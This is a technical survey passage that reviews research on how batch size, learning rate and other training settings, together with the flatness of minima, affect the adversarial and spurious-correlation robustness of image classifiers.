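Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, tested whether the learning-rate explanation also holds for robustness. They trained networks on clean images for 100 epochs in three ways. The first kept the learning rate at 0.01 for every batch size. The second kept the ratio of learning rate to batch size at 0.00015625, which gives a learning rate of 0.01 at a batch size of 64 and 0.32 at 2,048. The third used the schedule Yao and colleagues described, with momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate that halves every five epochs.

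With that schedule, they reproduced the falling robustness and rising curvature, although their accuracies under attack differed from the original results. The trend also appeared under PGD, which makes it less likely that FGSM alone created it. With a constant ratio, clean accuracy, accuracy under both attacks and the top eigenvalue barely changed as the batch size grew.

This is the most direct evidence against batch size as an independent cause. It also separates the effect of the learning rate from that of the number of steps. Every run lasted 100 epochs, so larger batches meant fewer steps even in the constant-ratio runs, yet robustness didn't suffer. Fewer steps therefore reduced robustness only when the learning rate was too small to compensate.

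The decaying schedule makes that problem worse. The learning rate halves every five epochs, so its sum over all 100 epochs equals that of only about ten epochs at 0.01. A large-batch run takes few steps before the rate becomes too small to move the weights far.

The momentum results fit this explanation too. In *How do SGD hyperparameters in natural training affect adversarial robustness?* (2020), Kamath and colleagues compared momentum values of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Higher momentum lowered curvature and usually improved robustness when the learning rate was fixed, but made little difference when the ratio of learning rate to batch size was held constant. Since momentum lengthens the effective step, it should help most where the steps are too short.

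They also found a case that contradicts the curvature account. For a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST with a fixed learning rate, larger batches raised both the top eigenvalue and the accuracy under FGSM and PGD. But the attack size was 0.3, ten times the size at which Ma and colleagues' SGD network had already lost most of its accuracy on the same dataset. An ordinarily trained network should have almost no accuracy at that size, so either the gains were small or the attack was failing on some images. The counterexample would be more convincing if it held at a smaller attack size and under AutoAttack.

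Kamath and colleagues report these results only as plots, without the variation between runs. All their attacks use the network's gradients, so the results don't show how batch size affects robustness to attacks without gradient access.

### Batch size in adversarial training

Most later tests with scaled learning rates or stronger attacks concern adversarial training. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) increased the learning rate linearly with batch size above 256. A batch size of 512 gave 0.88 points more robust accuracy than the default of 128. With additional unlabelled data, the largest size tested, 1,024, was best by at least 0.66 points. Larger batches therefore helped, whereas Yao and colleagues found the opposite trend in ordinary training.

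On ImageNet, *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports that reducing the batch size from 4,096 to 1,024 or 2,048 improved robustness by about one point, while 512 and 8,192 were slightly worse than 4,096. These differences are much smaller than the 29 points in the C1 table. Adversarial training directly penalizes sensitivity to small perturbations, so batch size may have little additional effect on robustness.

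*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tuned batch size and learning rate together, using accuracy under a PGD attack on the margin between class scores. The best batch size was 1,024 for datasets of up to 10 million images and 2,048 for larger ones. The best learning rate fell from 0.3 to 0.1 as the datasets grew, whereas the linear rule would raise it in proportion to batch size. This is a poor test of the rule because dataset size changed too. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) compared batches of 64, 128 and 256 in adversarial training and found that batch size mainly changed the amount of gradient noise.

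None of these studies repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment on ordinarily trained networks using a scaled learning rate and AutoAttack. A repeat would need perturbations well below 0.02, where small-batch networks still have enough accuracy for a difference to show.

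## Changing the learning rate alone

Kamath and colleagues found that batch size hardly affected robustness when the learning rate grew in proportion to it, so the learning rate is a more likely cause of the differences in robustness. Two studies from 2025 varied the learning rate directly. One found that a larger learning rate made networks more vulnerable to one kind of attack and less vulnerable to another. The other found that it made networks rely less on misleading cues. Both build on earlier work on how large steps affect training.

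### How the learning rate limits sharpness

As in the calculation for large batches, gradient descent on a quadratic loss can converge only where the curvature is below $2/\eta$. With a curvature of 20, the error shrinks at a learning rate of $\eta = 0.09$, where the limit is about 22, and grows without bound at $\eta = 0.11$, where the limit is about 18.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that this limit matters a great deal for neural networks when every step uses the whole training set, even though network losses aren't quadratic. While the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, it tends to keep rising. In one run, they trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at $\eta = 0.01$. The sharpness climbed to $2/0.01 = 200$, the weights began to oscillate along the most curved direction, and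 about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training didn't diverge. The loss kept falling overall, with many ups and downs, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. They named this regime the edge of stability.

They also cut the learning rate partway through a run, from $2/200$ to $2/300$. Sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only at the new limit of 300. The learning rate therefore limits sharpness, and lowering the rate raises the limit.

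The ceiling is low enough to affect the training of ordinary networks. When Cohen and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the ceiling throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At $\eta = 0.16$, where the ceiling is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) later constructed a simple function that behaves the same way and explained why training on it ends with a sharpness just below $2/\eta$.

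The exact rule holds only for full-batch training. With mini-batches, sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, although larger steps still lead to flatter regions. Under cross-entropy loss, sharpness also tends to drop late in training, as the gaps between output scores widen. Most training recipes shrink the learning rate toward zero, which raises the limit on sharpness before training ends. Cohen and colleagues don't claim that sharpness affects accuracy on new data.

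### Transferred attacks and query attacks

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) measured how the learning rate affects robustness to two black-box attackers. A transfer attacker uses substitute networks, as in Andreina and colleagues' experiments. A query attacker sends altered images to the target network and uses the network's output scores to improve them.

They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD for up to 200 epochs. They changed one setting at a time from the defaults, which were a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 128. Every perturbation could shift each pixel by up to $8/255$. The transfer attack used ten substitute models with various architectures, all trained with the default settings. The query attack was Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, with 500 queries per image. Each attack used 1,000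 test images, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.004 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 doubled accuracy under the query attack but eliminated it under the transfer attack. Neither attack uses the target network's weights. Full AutoAttack, which does, would probably leave ordinarily trained networks like these with little accuracy at any learning rate.

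### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zimmer and Karame explain these trends with two properties, smoothness and gradient similarity. A model is smooth when its loss has low curvature with respect to the input image. Yao and colleagues also measured this curvature, using the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the input gradients of the target model and a substitute model.

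They argue that a small learning rate lets training end in a sharper minimum, and that the resulting network is also less smooth in its input. Sharpness in the weights does not necessarily carry over to the input, so they also measured input curvature on 100 images and found that it rose as the learning rate fell. They then compared the targets' input gradients with those of a substitute model trained at a learning rate of 0.1, using all 10,000 test images. The median cosine similarity was about 0.25 for targets trained at high learning rates and approached zero for those trained at low ones.

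The cosine matters because of how a transferred perturbation works. Suppose it has $\ell_2$ length $\epsilon$ and points along the substitute's gradient. To first order, it raises the target's loss by

$$\epsilon\, \|g\| \cos\theta ,$$

where $g$ is the target's input gradient and $\theta$ the angle between the two gradients. At a cosine of 0.25, the attacker gets a quarter of the increase that the target's own gradient would give. At a cosine of zero, the first-order effect vanishes.

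A query attacker learns about the target directly, so similarity to a substitute is irrelevant. What counts is how far the image must move before the label changes. Zimmer and Karame use an existing lower bound on that distance,

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{c}{\|g\|} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\|g\|^3},$$

where $c$ is the rise in loss needed to change the label and $\sigma$ is the input curvature. With $c = 1$ and $\|g\| = 5$, the bound is 0.2 at zero curvature and 0.12 at $\sigma = 5$. A less smooth network can therefore fail after a smaller change, which fits the lower query robustness at small learning rates.

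Their formal argument about transfer is weaker than their measurements. They adapt an upper bound on the probability that an attack transfers and state that the bound falls when the target becomes less smooth. Each network contributes a fraction of the form

$$\frac{\xi}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \sigma\epsilon^2}$$

to the bound. Here $\xi$ is the network's average loss, $\ell_{\min}$ its smallest loss on a wrong label, $B$ a limit on its gradient, $S$ the highest gradient similarity and $\sigma$ the input curvature. Raising $\sigma$ makes the denominator smaller and the bound larger, which is the opposite of their statement. Only a lower $S$ reduces the bound, and not by much. If $S$ fell from 0.25 to 0, the factor in parentheses would go from 1.79 to 1.71. The case for their account of transfer therefore rests on the measured cosines.

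### Comparisons at equal clean accuracy

Clean accuracy rose by 12 points between learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.1, so the main trend comes from networks with different clean accuracy. The networks trained at 0.01 and 0.4, a 40-fold difference in learning rate, both had a clean accuracy of 0.93. Their accuracy was 0.01 and 0.00 under the transfer attack, and 0.22 and 0.26 under the query attack. The four-point difference under the query attack is smaller than the noise, since accuracy under that attack was 0.26, 0.29, 0.34 and 0.28 in the four Zimmer and Karame experiments that used the default settings. Among learning rates that give a good classifier, the effect on robustness to either attack is too small to detect.

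The large gains against transferred attacks came with a loss of clean accuracy, but lower accuracy alone didn't produce them. The sweeps over the other settings contain networks with the same clean accuracy to compare:

| Clean accuracy | Setting changed from the default | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | Learning rate 0.0002 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
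| 0.84 | Weight decay 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.84 | Momentum 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 0.91 | Learning rate 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.91 | Batch size 2,048 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 0.91 | Weight decay 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

At 0.84, the small learning rate gave six times the transfer robustness of heavy weight decay, while all three networks did about equally badly under the query attack. Some of the rise in query robustness with the learning rate may therefore reflect better classifiers. At 0.91, the small learning rate and the large batch again beat heavy weight decay against transferred attacks. The networks that resisted transfer were those whose training had the least regularizing effect.

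In separate sweeps, cutting weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.000004 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from zero to 0.41, with clean accuracy at 0.87. The gain was erratic and fell to 0.16 at a weight decay of 0.000001. Batch size had no effect up to 256 but a clear effect from 1,024 up. Changing momentum between 0.8 and 0.95 made no difference.

Zimmer and Karame also conclude that more weight decay, less momentum and smaller batches improve query robustness, but the evidence from single networks is weak. Accuracy under the query attack stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 for batch sizes from 32 to 1,024. As weight decay increased, this accuracy rose from 0.27 to a peak of 0.34 at 0.00008, then fell to 0.16 at the heaviest settings. The learning-rate trend is clearer in groups of three networks, each trained on a separate third of the data, with their scores averaged. As the learning rate increased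 from 0.0001 to 0.1, a group's accuracy under the query attack rose from 0.20 to 0.48, but its clean accuracy also rose, from 0.75 to 0.92.

On ImageNet, increasing the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 raised clean accuracy from 0.47 to 0.69 and accuracy under the query attack from 0.12 to 0.34, but lowered accuracy under the transfer attack from 0.20 to 0.11. These changes went in the same directions as on CIFAR-10, but the network trained at 0.001 was 22 points less accurate on clean images and nine points more accurate under the transfer attack. Learning rates of 0.04 and 0.2 both gave a clean accuracy of 0.68, and accuracy under each attack differed by only two points between them.

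They also searched 100 combinations of all four settings for networks that resist both attacks. The best network reached 0.87 clean accuracy, 0.51 under the transfer attack and 0.30 under the query attack. In the learning-rate sweep, the network with the same clean accuracy reached 0.39 and 0.21. The best network used a learning rate of 0.13, slightly above the default, with a batch size of 1,024 and very little weight decay. Its ratio of learning rate to batch size was about a sixth of the default. So a network can resist transferred attacks without a small learning rate if the batch is large enough. Adversarial training, at about the same clean accuracy, was still 18 points more accurate under the transfer attack and 38 points more accurate under the query attack.

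### Large learning rates and misleading cues

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tests robustness to spurious correlations, which are misleading cues, such as the backgrounds in Waterbirds, that arise without an attacker. Most of its datasets combine a simple cue with a harder feature that always determines the label. In Colored MNIST, the cue is the digit's colour, and its shape determines the label. In MNIST-CIFAR, each image pairs a CIFAR-10 picture, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit that usually agrees with it. Double MNIST pairs a dim digit with a brighter, misleading one, and in Corrupted CIFAR-10 the cue is the type of image damage.

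In Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, 2.5 percent of the training images break the correlation. The share is usually 10 percent in the other two datasets. The test sets are unbiased, so the cue gives no information about the label. Barsbey and colleagues trained each network at a constant learning rate, with no weight decay, until it classified every training image correctly. They used at least three random seeds and raised the learning rate across runs until training diverged or test accuracy collapsed. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy over each range of learning rates.

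| Dataset | Network | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001 to 0.5 | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35.2 | 47.8 |
| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
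| CelebA (worst group) | Swin Transformer | 0.0000001 to 0.0001 | 40.9 | 48.2 |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, and by much more in deep networks than in the fully connected one. The effect was smaller on real photographs. Barsbey and colleagues used AdamW to train an ImageNet-pretrained transformer on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. Worst-group accuracy varied by only seven percentage points over a thousandfold range of learning rates, and even the best network misclassified more than half of the worst group. The paper reports a similar pattern on Waterbirds, but only as a plot.

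The controls are better than in most studies of this kind. Every network fitted the training set completely, so undertraining can't explain the failures at small learning rates. Training further until the loss fell below 0.00001 changed test accuracy very little. The pattern also held with Adam and with schedules that lower the learning rate during training. But the tables omit accuracy on test data that keep the training correlation, so part of the gain could come from better classification in general.

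Tuning other settings could produce nearly the same accuracy as tuning the learning rate. On Colored MNIST with ResNet18, the best learning rate gave 92.2 percent, compared with 91.2 for momentum, 90.3 for batch size and 89.7 for L2 regularization. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimization, which seeks flat minima by lowering the loss at the worst nearby weights, reached 91.0 percent. On MNIST-CIFAR, however, it reached only 34.1 percent, compared with 47.5 for the learning rate, which suggests that flatness isn't the whole reason large learning rates help. Combining a high learning rate with L2 regularization gave the best accuracy on all three datasets where it was tested.

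Large learning rates also made networks easier to compress. Barsbey and colleagues deleted between 10 and 90 percent of a network's neurons or filters and recorded the share of test accuracy that remained. For ResNet18 on Colored MNIST, this share ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 across the learning rates they tried. Among the other settings they varied one at a time, only L1 regularization, which pushes many weights to zero, did better, at 0.86. Combining a high learning rate with L2 regularization reached 0.87.

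### How a few exceptions come to dominate the loss

Barsbey and colleagues propose a mechanism that depends on the size of the output scores. Networks tend to learn simple cues before complex features, so early in training a network correctly classifies images that follow the cue and misclassifies the exceptions. A large learning rate makes the weights and scores grow quickly, so the network is very confident in these mistakes.

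Cross-entropy loss is much larger for confident mistakes than for confident correct answers. If the chosen class leads the other class by one point and all scores are multiplied by a large $k$, the loss is about $e^{-k}$ on a correct answer and about $k$ on a wrong one. When 2.5 percent of images are exceptions that contradict the cue the network relies on, they contribute 10 percent of the total loss at $k = 1$ and 95 percent at $k = 5$. The gradient then comes mostly from the exceptions, as if they had been given extra weight, and pushes the network away from the cue. A small learning rate does not create this pressure, so the network can keep the cue and memorize the few images that contradict it.

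The evidence for this mechanism is mainly correlational. Across learning rates, test accuracy closely tracked the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training. A further experiment tested when a high learning rate matters by training ResNet18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 at 0.1 and cutting the rate to 0.001 after various numbers of steps. Cutting it after about 1,000 steps, or two passes through the training data at a batch size of 100, kept nearly the full benefit.

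*Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) had already proposed that the initial learning rate changes what a network learns first. Li, Wei and Ma added a small patch that networks could easily memorize to CIFAR-10 images. About 20 percent of the images had no patch, 16 percent contained only the patch, and 64 percent had both patch and picture. A network with a small initial learning rate learned the patch almost immediately and then learned little from the pictures that had the patch. It reached 70 percent accuracy on clean images, compared with about 83 percent when trained the same way on the unmodified dataset. A network with a large initial learning rate did not learn the patch until the rate dropped at epoch 30.

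Li and colleagues attribute this to noise. In the two-layer network they analyse, fitting the patch requires a precise pattern of active units, and large noisy steps keep disrupting that pattern. Adding noise inside a network trained at a small learning rate had a similar benefit, raising validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.72 points. In their account, a large learning rate prevents the network from learning the cue at first, whereas in Barsbey and colleagues' account the network learns the cue and then discards it. The difference may come from the cues, since Li and colleagues designed their patch to be hard for a simple classifier to fit, while a colour is easy to fit.

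### Why the effects differ between tests

A larger learning rate has several effects, and different ones matter for different robustness tests. It smooths the loss around each image, which should make every attack harder. But it also makes the network's input gradients more similar to those of other networks trained in the usual way, and on CIFAR-10 this outweighed the smoothing for transferred attacks. Query attacks depend only on the target network, so the smoothing affects them but the gradient similarity doesn't. Spurious correlations don't involve small perturbations, so a network that ignores the background of a photograph may still change its answer when every pixel shifts by 0.03.

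The result for transferred attacks also depends on the learning rate the attacker uses to train the substitutes. All ten substitutes used the default rate of 0.1, so a target trained at 0.1 resembled them more than one trained at 0.0001. If substitutes trained at 0.0001 could fool the small-rate target, its robustness would come only from having a different learning rate than the substitutes. If they also failed, networks trained at small learning rates would have gradients that differ even from one another's, and the protection would be more general. Zimmer and Karame attacked only with substitutes trained at 0.1, so their results fit both explanations.

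## Testing whether flat minima explain robustness

Yao and colleagues linked the fragility of large-batch networks to sharp minima, and Zimmer and Karame explained part of the learning-rate effect the same way. But sharpness is about changes to the weights, whereas an attacker changes the input. The usual argument connecting the two is that a layer multiplies its weights by its input, so a small change to the input often has the same effect as a small change to the weights. At a flat minimum, a small change to the weights barely raises the loss, so a small change to the input should barely raise it either.

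### From weight gradients to input gradients

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, worked this out for the first layer. Let $W_1$ be its weight matrix, $x$ the input, and $g$ the gradient of the network's output $f$ with respect to the product $W_1x$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{W_1} f = g\,x^\top, \qquad \nabla_x f = W_1^\top g .$$

Both gradients contain the same vector $g$. The norm of the weight gradient is $\|g\|\,\|x\|$. The norm of the input gradient is at most $\|W_1\|\,\|g\|$, where $\|W_1\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Eliminating $\|g\|$ gives

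$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W_1\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_{W_1} f\| .$$

To bring in flatness, Ma and Ying consider a network that fits every training target exactly under squared loss. The Hessian of $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ is $\nabla f\,\nabla f^\top + (f-y)\nabla^2 f$, and the second term vanishes when $f=y$. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, its trace, is then the average squared weight gradient, so

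$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W_1\|^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\;\mathrm{Tr}(H) .$$

A flat minimum therefore keeps the output from changing quickly around the training inputs, provided the first-layer weights aren't too large and the inputs aren't too small. Benoit Dherin and colleagues (2022) called the left-hand side geometric complexity and argued that several common training methods, including flatness regularization, keep it low.

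The condition on the weights matters. In the three-frequency regression, GD and signGD reached equally flat solutions with the same weight gradients, but their different weights gave them different input gradients.

Ma and Ying found that, in ordinary training, solutions with small weight gradients also had small input gradients. They trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional network, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate at a batch size of 20 and the batch size at a learning rate of 0.1. Large learning rates and small batches made both gradients smaller. However, a small average input gradient doesn't guarantee robustness, as Yao and colleagues' comparison of batch sizes showed.

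One reason becomes clear if we make the link exact. An input change $\Delta$ adds $W_1\Delta$ to the first layer's product. The weight change

$$E = \frac{W_1\Delta\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

adds the same amount, because $Ex = W_1\Delta$, and its norm is at most $\|W_1\|\,\|\Delta\|/\|x\|$. So if the loss on one image stays low under every weight change of size up to $\rho$, it also stays low under every input change of size up to $\rho\|x\|/\|W_1\|$. Suppose that $\|x\| = 28$, which is typical of a CIFAR image with pixel values around one half, and that $\|W_1\| = 2$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The network would then withstand every $\ell_2$ attack up to 1.4. Ordinarily trained networks often fail at a tenth of that.

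The condition fails because researchers measure flatness on the average loss over many images. They compute sharpness by finding a single weight change that raises this average, while an attacker chooses a separate change for each image. If a weight change ruins the prediction for one image in a thousand, the average loss barely changes. Convolutional layers weaken the link further because they apply the same small filter at every position, so most input changes have no equivalent change to the filter.

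### The rescaling objection

Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017) that one can change sharpness without changing a network's predictions. Take a two-layer network $f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(10z) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, multiplying $W_1$ by 10 and dividing $W_2$ by 10 leaves every output the same, so clean and robust accuracy stay the same too. But the second layer now receives inputs ten times as large, which makes its gradient ten times as large and its curvature a hundred times as large. The first layer's curvature falls by a factor of a hundred.

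Two networks can compute the same function and differ greatly in sharpness. The smallest example has one weight per layer, $f = uvx$, with squared loss, a perfect fit and $x = 1$. The curvature is $v^2$ for the first weight and $u^2$ for the second, so the total is 2 when $u=v=1$ and 100.01 when $u=10$ and $v=0.1$. The function and its input gradient, $uv = 1$, are the same in both cases. Raw sharpness therefore can't be what makes a network fragile, although it may still correlate with the cause.

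Yao and colleagues answered that in their experiments the network stayed the same and only hyperparameters changed. This rules out deliberate rescaling, but training can also rescale a network by itself. Their CIFAR-10 networks C1 and C2 use batch normalization, which cancels the scale of the layer before it. Multiplying such a layer's weights by $c$ leaves the outputs unchanged and divides the curvature by $c^2$. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, so each plain SGD step lengthens them:

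$$\|w_{t+1}\|^2 = \|w_t\|^2 + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

Weight decay would counteract this growth in the weights, but Yao and colleagues used none. Their batch-16 run took 128 times as many steps per epoch as their batch-2,048 run, so its weights may have grown larger, and that alone may make its minimum look flatter. They don't report weight norms. Their MNIST network showed the same trend without batch normalization, so growing weights can't be the full explanation.

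Later researchers built measures that rescaling doesn't change. Adaptive sharpness, which Jungmin Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets each weight move in proportion to its size. In the one-weight-per-layer example, this amounts to multiplying each curvature by the square of its weight and adding the results, which gives $1+1=2$ before rescaling and $0.01\times100 + 100\times0.01 = 2$ afterwards. Relative flatness, from Henning Petzka and colleagues, multiplies the trace of one layer's Hessian by the squared norm of that layer's weights, which cancels the factor of 100 in the same way.

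These measures don't correct for the scale of the output scores, so a more confident network still looks flatter. Some researchers also divide the scores by their standard deviation across classes before measuring sharpness.

### Sharpness and accuracy across trained models

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) used these corrections to test whether flatter models do better on new data, including shifted data. It measured the rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher test error minus the share in which it has the lower one. A value of 1 means that the flatter model always has the lower test error.

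They began with 56 vision transformers that others had trained on ImageNet with different augmentation, weight decay and dropout. Clean test error ranged from 21.8 to 37.2 percent. The correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative on ImageNet and on three shifted test sets: artistic renditions, sketches, and photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to misclassify.

The next group was 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Other researchers had fine-tuned 71 of them on ImageNet with random hyperparameters. The sharper versions consistently did better on the shifted sets. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the learning rate. A small rate leaves the original CLIP features mostly intact, which helps under shift, and small rates are also associated with sharper minima. The correlation therefore probably doesn't mean that sharpness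 itself helps.

The cleanest test used 50 copies of the language model BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in random seed. Their accuracy was about the same on ordinary test data but varied widely on sentences written to defeat shortcuts based on shared words, ranging between 5 and 55 percent on one group of these sentences. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

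They also trained 200 residual networks and 200 transformers on CIFAR-10, keeping only those with at most 1 percent training error. Among residual networks with the same data augmentation, flatter networks had lower test error. Across all residual networks, the correlation between sharpness and test error was weak, at 0.30 in one case and $-0.36$ in another. For the transformers, it reached $-0.68$ without score normalization. The pattern was even less clear on corrupted images. Sharpness tracked the learning rate in both families, which agrees with the learning-rate limit Cohen and colleagues found.

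Andriushchenko and colleagues tested natural shifts and corruptions but not attacks, though a small model in the same paper is relevant to attacks. The model predicts $\langle x, \beta\rangle$ with $\beta_i = u_iv_i$, so it multiplies each input feature by two weights in sequence. They computed several kinds of adaptive sharpness at a minimum of the loss, for features that are uncorrelated and equally strong. The average rise in loss under random weight changes equals $\|\beta\|_1$ under one way of scaling the changes and $\|\beta\|_2^2$ under another. The worst-case rise equals $\|\beta\|_\infty$ under the first scaling.

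By the duality between attack norms and weight norms, these quantities determine a linear model's sensitivity to $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, respectively. So even in this simple model, the right sharpness measure depends on the attack, and the best measure for one threat model may be misleading for another. The exact formulas assume that only one $\beta$ fits the data. In a simulation with 200 networks and 200 inputs, where many solutions fit, the average-case measure still approximated $\|\beta\|_1$ well.

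Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, studied attacks directly, but in adversarially trained networks. These networks suffer from robust overfitting, in which the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images eventually rises. Stutz et al. used scale-invariant measures of how much the loss on attacked images grows when the weights change, and found that flatter networks kept more of their robustness on new images. Because they measured the flatness of the adversarial loss, their result bears on whether robustness learned in training carries over to test data, not on whether an ordinarily trained network with a flat clean loss is robust.

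### Flat regions that contain adversarial examples

In *The Uncanny Valley*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) measured relative flatness at individual images during an attack. They trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD, ran PGD for ten steps with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $8/255$, and computed the sharpness at each intermediate image. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step, when the image was crossing into a wrong class, then fell to almost zero while the loss kept growing. On CIFAR-100, the unaltered images already lay in fairly sharp regions, but the attack again ended in very flat ones. They call these flat regions uncanny valleys because the loss surface there looks as flat as it does around a correctly classified image.

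A closed formula explains the pattern. For one image, with class probabilities $\hat y_j$, last-layer weights $w$ and last-layer inputs $\phi$, the relative sharpness is

$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \;\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)\;\sum_i \phi_i^2 .$$

The true label doesn't appear in this expression. With two classes, the middle factor is 0.0198 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, 0.5 at the decision boundary, and 0.0198 again when the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99. At a single image, flatness therefore largely measures confidence, whether or not the prediction is correct.

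Adversarial training moved the flat valleys further away. With training perturbations below $4/255$, sharpness still rose and then fell during an attack, but it began to fall later. For networks trained with perturbations above $5/255$, images under the same attacks stayed in sharp regions. By this measure, a more robust network can look sharper around an attacked image because the attack has only reached the decision boundary.

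Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, then tried to prove what flatness does guarantee. Suppose that the layers before the last one change their output by at most $L$ times any change in the input, and that this output $\phi$ always has length at least $r$. An input change of length $\delta$ then moves $\phi$ by at most a fraction $L\delta/r$ of its own length. They write the move as $\Delta A\phi$, with $A$ a rotation or reflection and $\Delta \le L\delta/r$. The last layer's scores become

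$$w(\phi + \Delta A\phi) = (w + \Delta\,wA)\,\phi ,$$

so the attack has the same effect as a change to the last layer's weights. A Taylor expansion then bounds the rise in loss by a term proportional to relative sharpness and $\delta^2$, plus a cubic remainder.

They conclude that flatness provides robustness near the images where it is measured but gives no information about the loss further away. They add that the bound isn't meant as a tight practical guarantee.

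### A counterexample to the guarantee

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a gap even in the local guarantee. A Taylor expansion also has a first-order term, which depends on the gradient. In the version for a whole dataset, Walter and colleagues drop this term because the gradient of the training loss is zero at a minimum. But only the average gradient is zero there, and the gradients for individual examples can be large as long as they cancel.

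Opazo's counterexample has three training examples, all with the input 1. Two have label 1 and one has label 0. The best possible model gives label 1 a probability of $2/3$, since the two examples with that label pull against the third. The weights are $(0, \log 2)$. If the input moves from 1 to 0.99, the loss for label 1 rises by

$$\log(1+2^{-0.99}) - \log(1+2^{-1}) \approx 0.00232 ,$$

whereas the published bound allows about 0.000011, less than a 210th of that.

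The gap also appears in trained networks, so the contradictory labels are not its only cause. Using five CIFAR-10 residual networks and 2,048 test images, Opazo moved each image's last-layer input in the direction that raises the loss fastest. When the move was 0.1 percent of the input's length, the missing first-order term was typically about ten times the sharpness term, and at 1 percent the two were about equal. With a loss tolerance of 0.1, the radius computed from curvature alone was too large for 24 percent of the network-image pairs. Because the tests changed the last layer's input directly, they show that the missing term matters but not how often a real attack on the image would exploit it.

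Restoring the term gives a bound that holds for every move $d$ of the last layer's input $\phi$:

$$\ell(\phi+d) - \ell(\phi) \le \|d\|\,\|\nabla_\phi \ell\| + \frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2 ,$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The curvature at the image has dropped out, because it can change along the way, as it does in the uncanny valley. What remains is the size of the gradient and the size of the weights. At a move of 1 percent, though, the bound was typically 38 times the actual rise in loss, so it is valid but loose.

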